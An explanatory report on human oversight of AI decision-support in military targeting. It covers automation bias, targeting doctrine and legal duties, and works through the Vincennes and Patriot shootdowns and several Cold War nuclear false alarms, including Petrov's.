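# Human oversight and situational awareness in AI-enabled military decision-making

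## How commanders see, decide and are checked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to merge reports from satellites, drones and intercepted calls, propose targets, and suggest which weapons to use. A person normally still approves the strike. Human oversight covers everyone who might catch a mistake: the analyst who questions a recommendation, the commander who refuses it, the investigator who later works out what went wrong, and legislators, judges and journalists outside the military. Software can shorten the time a person has to notice an error, and secrecy keeps most of the evidence from outsiders. The US military has been moving such software from experiments to widespread use, most recently in Iran, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*.

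### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides it into three levels: noticing what is present (perception), understanding what it means (comprehension), and predicting what will happen next (projection).

An analyst looking at a satellite image perceives a building with a long roof, a wall and four trucks at a loading bay. To comprehend the scene, she has to decide whether the trucks carry ammunition or flour, which she may not be able to tell from the image alone. She may need an intercepted call, a series of older images, or someone who knows the town. To project, she has to predict who will be there when the bomb arrives, perhaps at six the next morning. If the building is a bakery, people will be queueing outside by then, even though the street is empty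 in her image.

An error at a lower level of situational awareness undermines every level above it, but getting the lower levels right doesn't ensure that the higher ones are right. The analyst can count the trucks correctly and still be wrong about the bakery. Some evidence also goes out of date faster than other evidence. A two-year-old image may still show the walls accurately but not how the building is used now. Software that finds every truck in a province improves perception, but it doesn't necessarily improve the commander's understanding of the province.

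### The targeting cycle

Armies spread this work across many people. The targeting cycle is the sequence from finding and checking a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. Countries divide it up differently. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), doctrine from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides the cycle into six phases, which can overlap.

| Phase | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
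| 1. Objectives and guidance | Sets aims, priorities and the criteria for identifying a target | The joint force commander, under direction from the president and defence secretary |
| 2. Target development | Studies possible targets, builds a file on each, checks them and ranks them | Intelligence analysts and targeting specialists; air, land and sea commanders nominate targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Matches weapons to the target and estimates their effects | Planners and weapons specialists |
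| 4. Decision and force assignment | Decides what to strike and assigns forces to do it | The commander and subordinate headquarters, with legal advice |
| 5. Planning and execution | Plans the mission in detail and carries it out | Units and crews |
| 6. Assessment | Judges what the strike did and whether to repeat it | Intelligence and operations staff |

Phase 2 contains two checks, vetting and validation. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Validation tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's standing orders on when it may use force. A target can therefore pass validation on bad evidence. For example, if the intelligence wrongly identifies a building as an ammunition store, a lawyer who relies on it and applies the law correctly will still conclude that the commander may attack the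 building.

Vetting is also optional. Commanders decide whether to request it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that analysts run a high risk of misdescribing or that may have both civilian and military uses. They reason that vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies and leave too little attention for the risky ones. If the agencies express doubt about a target, the commander learns how uncertain the intelligence is but keeps the authority to strike.

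Civil affairs staff also advise on protecting civilians and protected sites. Lawyers interpret the law of war and the rules of engagement for the planners, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Some armed forces have civilian harm mitigation staff, who look for civilians at risk before a strike and try to learn from harm afterwards. Targets with a high probability of civilian damage or serious political fallout can be referred to the defence secretary or the president.

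How much of this a target receives depends on how much time planners have. In deliberate targeting, they find the target early enough to include it in the plan. In dynamic targeting, they find it too late and usually have to act within the current day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target and may find a fixed one late, so the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

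### Why armies want speed

Much of the emphasis on speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the early 1970s described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means fitting new observations into an understanding of the situation, which is roughly what Endsley calls comprehension. After acting, a fighter observes the result and starts the loop again. The side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has understood it, so the opponent bases its decisions on conditions that no longer exist.

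A commander who can complete Boyd's loop quickly can also wait for more information before committing. The loop is therefore not necessarily advice to act as early as possible, although it is often read that way.

Decision-support software is used in three of the four steps. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that it helps people observe and orient by sorting raw intelligence into one picture, and helps them decide by generating and ranking courses of action. The paper traces such software to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers now use machine learning to train much of it on data instead of writing out the rules by hand, which makes it more capable but its reasoning harder to follow.

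### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather data and give people assessments or recommendations, leaving the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian, whereas the same error by a decision-support system harms no one unless a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is therefore the safeguard against the system's errors. US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems.

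In a scenario from the memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask a system to find targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby, and returns a ranked list with sources, confidence levels and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for an option that uses only forces already in position. The new option involves a munition with a larger blast, so the commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of escape against the added danger to civilians.

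People make a real decision, but by the time the commander and lawyer get involved, the software has already shaped which targets are on the list, their order, and which two or three ways of striking are being considered. They don't discuss targets the system missed or readings of the evidence it ranked low.

The terms for the human role are less precise than they sound. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before it happens. In the other common arrangement, often called "human on the loop", the machine acts by itself and a person can only interrupt it. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air defence missile can work both ways, with the operator engaging the target in manual mode and the system engaging it in "auto-fire" mode. If the operator is too confused, distracted or slow to act, the system holds fire in manual mode but launches in auto-fire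 mode.

The distinction can erode without any deliberate change. An operator who approves one recommendation after another without examining them is formally in the loop, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that the software is then in effect an autonomous weapon. The opening remarks in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, suggest one way this could happen. Targeting used to involve many small steps with a person at each. Software can combine those steps into a single output, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust the system.

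### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a system labels a bakery an ammunition store and the analyst passes the label on. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the system shows no warning about civilians, so nobody checks for people queuing outside the bakery. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is correct, as when the system identifies the building as a bakery but an officer who distrusts it orders the strike on a hunch.

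Agreeing with a machine is a bias only when a person relies on it more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An operator who approves all of them makes ten errors. A second operator, keen to look independent, rejects 30 at random. On average, that operator rejects 27 good recommendations and three bad ones, and still approves seven bad ones. An overseer can therefore learn very little from an approval rate. The overseer needs to know how often operators catch wrong recommendations, and measuring that requires someone to know which ones were wrong. Errors of omission are even harder to count because they never appear on the list of recommendations.

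The ICRC singles out output that fits what the user already expected as more likely to be over-trusted. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, adds that anchoring, the pull of the first number a person hears, also makes over-trust more likely. If software estimates during capabilities analysis that four civilians will die, the commander deciding in the next phase may settle near four even when later information suggests a different number. Dorsey also worries that a commander who follows recommendations for long enough may lose the ability to do the assessment unaided, and with it the ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

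### A commander's legal duties

The main rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate, a test known as proportionality. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers the core duties customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

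"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. Better software can therefore raise the standard by making more checks practicable. If a quick search would show that the building is a bakery, a staff that never ran the search will find that omission harder to justify.

Proportionality has no formula, and courts and lawyers judge it by the reasonable-commander standard. Dorsey describes this as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions, in good faith and on the information known at the time. A commander who bombs a bakery by mistake after careful checks may therefore have broken no law. But commanders also have a duty to verify, so they cannot easily plead ignorance, since what they knew depends partly on what their staff looked for. The ICRC considers relying only on one system's output unlikely to be enough.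 It is much less settled how much a reasonable commander has to know about the ways a particular system fails.

### Who checks, and what they need to see

The operator is the first check on a system's recommendation. To question it, the operator needs to see the dated evidence behind it and know roughly what the system gets wrong. The ICRC would also want the operator to have a second source for comparison, enough time to assess the recommendation, and the practical ability to disregard it.

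Commanders and legal advisers mostly work from a file that others have prepared. They need to know how old the intelligence is, whether anyone vetted it, and what the civilian damage estimate leaves out. Dorsey describes the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which several armed forces have used. If staff expect fewer civilian deaths than the cutoff, a strike may go ahead without approval from higher up. An estimate that is too low can therefore mislead the commander and also prevent a more senior commander from reviewing the strike.

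After something goes wrong, internal investigators need a record of what people saw at the time, because someone may have corrected the database entry since. They also need to trace an output back through the data and design choices behind it, which Blanchard and Bruun expect to be difficult with AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs and to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target.

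All of these people provide internal oversight, meaning checks from inside the armed forces. External oversight comes from legislators, courts, international bodies, journalists and the public. Legislators have to judge a whole way of working, so they need the rules, staffing, number of strikes and error rates, some of which they can receive in closed session. A court needs evidence about one decision and the legal power to hear the case. Journalists and the public usually start with the damaged building, satellite pictures, weapon fragments and witnesses. They may be able to prove within days that the building was a bakery, but they cannot open the files that show why anybody thought otherwise.

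### What happens to the time saved

Holland Michel reports estimates that software could cut some target searches and analyses from hours to minutes, and others from minutes to seconds. The hopeful view is that this gives commanders more time to think. Staff who no longer search footage by hand can compare options, look for civilians or wait for another source. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the software creates this opportunity. Using the time this way would also fit Boyd's point about committing late.

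The less hopeful view is that the saved time goes into more strikes. Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster work means attacks can follow one another quickly and can happen before better information arrives. The ICRC points out that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, called "tactical patience". More strikes are not always better on military grounds either. The U.S. Air Force cautions that targeting disconnected from the commander's objectives turns into "target servicing", in which staff simply match available weapons to the targets on a list.

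Suppose a targeting team works ten hours a day and spends an hour on each target, 50 minutes assembling the file and ten checking it, so it handles ten targets a day. Software then cuts the assembly time to five minutes. The team can either stay at ten targets and check each one for 55 minutes, or keep the ten-minute check and handle 40. If one target in 20 is wrong and slips past a ten-minute check, the old routine produces one mistaken strike every two days, while the 40-target routine produces two a day, even though each target gets the same scrutiny as before. At 40 targets a day, the error rate would have to fall to one in 80 to bring the number of mistakes back to its original level.

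Better software might achieve that, and an army fighting for survival may have good reasons to want the 40 targets. Either way, commanders and the people who set their quotas make the choice, at least when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. A warship's crew watching an unidentified aircraft approach has no such choice, because the aircraft's approach limits how long they have to decide.

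## Air defence crews and automation: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes crew had accurate data on their consoles but believed something that contradicted it, while the Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their software.

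### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq war. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence staff had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with the boats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late.

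Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the data tapes from Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, displays and missiles, so they could compare what Aegis recorded with what people said at the time. Much of the dispute concerns the aircraft's transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Mode II codes are military, but both airliners and warplanes can answer in Mode III.

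| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 900 feet over Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away; Mode III code 6760 | Operators begin following the track |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet and climbing, 34 miles away; still only Mode III | An operator sees Mode II code 1100, which the crew associate with Iranian F-14s, and reports a possible F-14; a colleague labels the track "F-14" on a large screen |
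| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles, climbing | The ship tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; an officer suggests a possible airliner, and the captain acknowledges him |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, then 12,000 feet at 14 | Near the end of this minute, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
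| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, climbing at 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05; the missiles hit 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet |

The Mode II code was probably real but came from another aircraft. The operator had selected Flight 655 on the runway and left that selection in place for almost 90 seconds, so his equipment kept accepting replies from around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, as atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. A sailor also checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

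The reported descent is harder to explain, because the operator's console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new evidence to fit it. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator may have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners mistook it for altitude.

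*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines a third possibility, that the crew confused the number ships used to label the airliner with another plane's. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another ship. Minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then entered 4474 would have seen data for the wrong plane. Fogarty found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out someone entering 4474.

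Several people could have caught the error. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on a smaller read-out at individual consoles. Rogers was busy with the boats and relied on the officer beside him for the air picture. He had moved that officer, his best in air defence, out of the usual coordinating post and replaced him with someone who had not finished qualifying for it. In about the final minute, the replacement repeatedly pressed buttons to assign a weapon and engage, but each time the system prompted him to select a weapon. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, concluded that the reassignment had removed a second check on reports. The experienced officer passed on the supposed descent without looking at the read-out in front of him, and told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

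By then Rogers believed that an F-14 from a military airfield was ignoring repeated warnings and diving towards his ship to support the gunboats. He had known about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds, but the first false report of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the wording of the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

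About 18 miles away, the crew of the frigate USS Sides were tracking the same plane. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, their electronics specialists correctly recognised its commercial transponder code, but their captain learned of this only after the shootdown. Two of the specialists recalled thinking it was a regular airline flight and telling a superior, who did not remember hearing it. The Sides crew may have read the data better because their ship was not in a gunfight, but their identification never reached Rogers.

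### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study, says that Aegis identified Iran Air 655 as civilian and climbing. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites that study, adds that the crew rejected the system's output, and treats the rejection as a case of algorithm aversion.

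The investigation supports the claim that Aegis showed Iran Air 655 climbing, but not the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a human judgment. Aegis supplied a Mode III code, which was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one. Ships had standing instructions to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until they knew otherwise. The only aircraft type attached to this track was "F-14", which a crew member had entered.

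The crew also did not knowingly reject the system's data. Most of the people whose judgment mattered never compared the spoken reports with the figures on their consoles. This was not algorithm aversion, because the system offered no advice to refuse, only measurements that people misread or failed to read. If the captain had decided to "trust the machine" by looking at the large screen, he would have seen his crew's mistake repeated there.

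There is official support for the weaker claim that better use of Aegis might have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied solely on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed, arguing that without the F-14 label the plane would still have been a possible enemy flying straight at the ship, and that it could have attacked even at 13,000 feet.

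Crowe goes too far in arguing that nothing on the consoles could have changed the decision. Rogers was still weighing evidence at 20 miles, where he held fire because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. All three officers were also judging their own armed forces, and they found no culpable conduct aboard the ship. The defence secretary then ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure, as the U.S. Department of Defense recorded in his approval of the findings.

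### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery's radar feeds a control station, whose computer calculates where an interceptor should meet its target. The software can also classify each track by its position, speed, transponder response and electronic emissions. In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they were not assigned to shoot down aircraft. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if the software misclassified it as a missile.

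Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft twice in 2003. In one case, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot it down, killing both men aboard. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that inquiries found the jet's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown. British investigators estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. They thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

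In the other case, the software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar, Fox News reported in *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode, in which the software identifies and ranks threats but a person has to order the shot. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic the default because a crew facing a ballistic missile has so little time. Kahn and colleagues found that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified track, although accounts often say that the batteries were on automatic. In those cases a human was formally in the loop, and approving the shot was an error of commission.

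John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, best explains why the approval added so little. Hawley and a colleague criticised crew training for relying on rote drills instead of practice in judgment. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to question it. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. He placed Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground", where the machine does too much for people to stay engaged in the task but is not reliable enough to work without them. Operators who mostly see correct classifications get very little practice at spotting errors.

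The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot shootdowns on three main weaknesses. Mode IV, the encrypted transponder system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data links between air defence units were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone" and unable to check its air picture against anyone else's. The Board also judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war.

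Patriot crews had trained for large missile raids, but in 30 days over Iraq their batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false alerts alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would be wrong. With 900 missiles instead of nine, fewer than one alert in 200 would be wrong. The trust that crews could reasonably place in the software during a raid of that size would be badly misplaced over Iraq. Two of the 11 actual Patriot launches hit allied aircraft.

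*Machine Failing* (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, disputes the emphasis on crews and military culture. It traces the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it, and argues that improving the Army's culture would not have prevented it. This is a fair warning against blaming the last operator. But the Board wanted changes to software, displays and training together, and a crew that knew what the classification rules tended to get wrong would have had some chance of catching a wrong classification.

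### Where "trust the machine less" helps

In both cases the main failure was in comprehension. The Vincennes crew misinterpreted the situation themselves by attaching a real signal to the wrong aircraft. This mistake then distorted their perception. Convinced that they were facing an F-14, they reported a descent that Aegis never recorded. The Patriot crews got the wrong interpretation from their software, and poor transponders and weak data links left them with little information that might contradict it. Projection then failed in both cases because the crews predicted attacks that were not coming.

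More doubt about the software would have helped the Patriot crews. They could, for example, have asked headquarters whether anyone else saw a missile, or waited a few seconds to see whether the track kept behaving like one. But a crew that hesitated over every alert might have let a real missile through. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

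Advice to trust Aegis less would have made things worse on the Vincennes. Rogers already depended on spoken reports, and if he had trusted the system less, he would have had nothing else to go on. His crew needed to question one another's reports and check the altitude, which would have taken only a glance.

Kahn and colleagues draw a related contrast between the services. Aegis and Patriot offer similar settings, from manual identification to automatic firing, but the Navy favoured human decisions and the Army favoured the machine's. On a Navy ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues' evidence for the Navy's attitude includes a 1991 training manual, which is later than the shootdown and so can't show how Rogers's crew trained. The manual does show that distrust of equipment doesn't necessarily make people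 slower to fire. It warns sailors that the transponder equipment may be faulty, then tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and they get no correct response.

### What changed, and whether it worked

After the Vincennes inquiry, Crist promised to correct the instruction that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and redesigning the displays so captains could pick out crucial information. He also wanted senior air defence officers to confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. Crist proposed a programme to test how stress affects crews, and the Navy later ran one called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers pointed to the design of the Aegis displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing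 belief. They also worked on a decision aid for crews.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode IV, improving data links and creating protected corridors for returning aircraft. The Board expected some of these changes to arrive with MEADS, a successor with all-round radar coverage that was supposed to replace Patriot by about 2015, but the Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy it. The Board also expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, which would require crews to exercise more judgment in less time.

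Later shootdowns suggest that the problem persists. In December 2024 a US Navy ship over the Red Sea mistook one of its own side's F/A-18 Super Hornets for a Houthi missile and shot it down, though both aviators survived. The Navy favours human decisions, yet it made the same mistake as the Patriot units. In early March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, without loss of life. New Lines Magazine reported that week that accounts differed on whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible. Until the cause is settled, the incident cannot be used as evidence for or against the Patriot reforms.

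A handful of accidents also can't show whether the error rate has fallen, since the rate depends on how many friendly aircraft the crews correctly left alone. Testers can measure the rate by mixing friendly aircraft with missiles in a simulator and counting which ones crews shoot at. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, said in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required such tests, with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It put the details of Patriot tests from that period in a classified report.

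## False warnings of nuclear attack and the rule that a human decides

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles face much the same problem as an air defence crew. When their screens show an attack, they have minutes to decide whether to believe it. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet systems gave several false warnings of attack. People recognised each error before anyone took an irreversible step, usually because they could compare the warning with evidence from another source.

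### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile itself some minutes later. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, combined the data and sent its analysis to three other command posts. One was in the Pentagon and another belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. These posts also received some satellite and radar data directly. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the false alarms, describes the use of two different physical signals as a critical cross-check.

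Warning time depended on where a missile was launched. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack from Soviet territory, but a radar system for detecting missiles launched from submarines near the American coast gave only three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Test software simulating an attack had somehow fed into the live display, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was a simulation. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon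 noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds, and an emergency conference rejected the warning in under six minutes.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown, however, told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear force to a higher alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's records, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

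Another serious false alarm came at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the next half hour from declassified documents. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon after, one of the screens showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

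Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigation that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The posts concluded this because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different things.

The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

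The alarm still lasted 33 minutes. At 2:49 a Pentagon officer raised the conference to a more senior level, which triggered further precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off although nobody still believed an attack was under way. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this explanation is too generous and that people were following a checklist that had no step for doubting the display. A second false alarm three days later supports Podvig's view. NORAD had deliberately returned its computers to the faulty configuration to find the error, the false missiles reappeared, and SAC sent its crews to start their engines again.

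Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of sending it to attack. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right if "premature reactions" include bombers taking off.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, reported 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed nothing. The former CIA director Robert Gates, whose account the National Security Archive quotes, blamed an exercise tape, which would put the call in November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it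 to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began in the middle of the night in Washington and the broken chip produced twos, which matches the figure of 2,200.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from Montana, followed by four more. The Soviet Union had recently added the satellites to its ground radars, hoping to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to about 30. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into a satellite's infrared sensor, where it registered as the glow of rocket exhaust.

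Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had about ten minutes to say whether the warning was genuine, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). A note published with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) says he took less than five minutes and relied largely on a guess.

Petrov had been taught that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles made no sense to him as the start of a war. He also worked on the system's software and knew it had flaws. He later mentioned that the ground radars had shown nothing, but this was weak evidence at the time. The radars could detect a missile only once it had risen above the horizon, about 15 minutes after the satellites did, so they would have shown nothing in the first five minutes of a real attack either.

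Petrov's decision therefore depended mostly on predicting how Americans would behave. His prediction was good, but it would have been wrong about an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had stronger evidence, because some of their sensors should already have detected the missiles on the screen if they had been real.

Petrov, whom popular accounts credit with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces planned mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed. But he did have to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong, without knowing what they would do if he stayed silent.

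The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflected sunlight could not cause a false warning from both angles at once. The satellites proved useful in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators. Russia's leaders could tell from the satellites that no attack was coming from the American missile fields.

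### How much one alarm should change a person's mind

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm means an attack is then:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so an officer who hears an alarm is almost certainly hearing a false one.

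Suppose there is also a second system with the same error rates. The two systems are independent if a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely.

| What the officer sees | Real attacks in 100 million days | False warnings in 100 million days | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
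| An alarm, and a second that repeats the first one's data | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two alarms, where 1% of the first system's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second | 98 | 101 | About 49% |
| One alarm, while an independent system that should see the attack shows nothing | 1 | 9,999 | About 0.01% |

The last row roughly describes the American alarms. The fourth row is the main concern for system design. If just one false alarm in 100 comes from a shared fault, the chance that an attack is real after two alarms is only about 50%, rather than nearly 100%.

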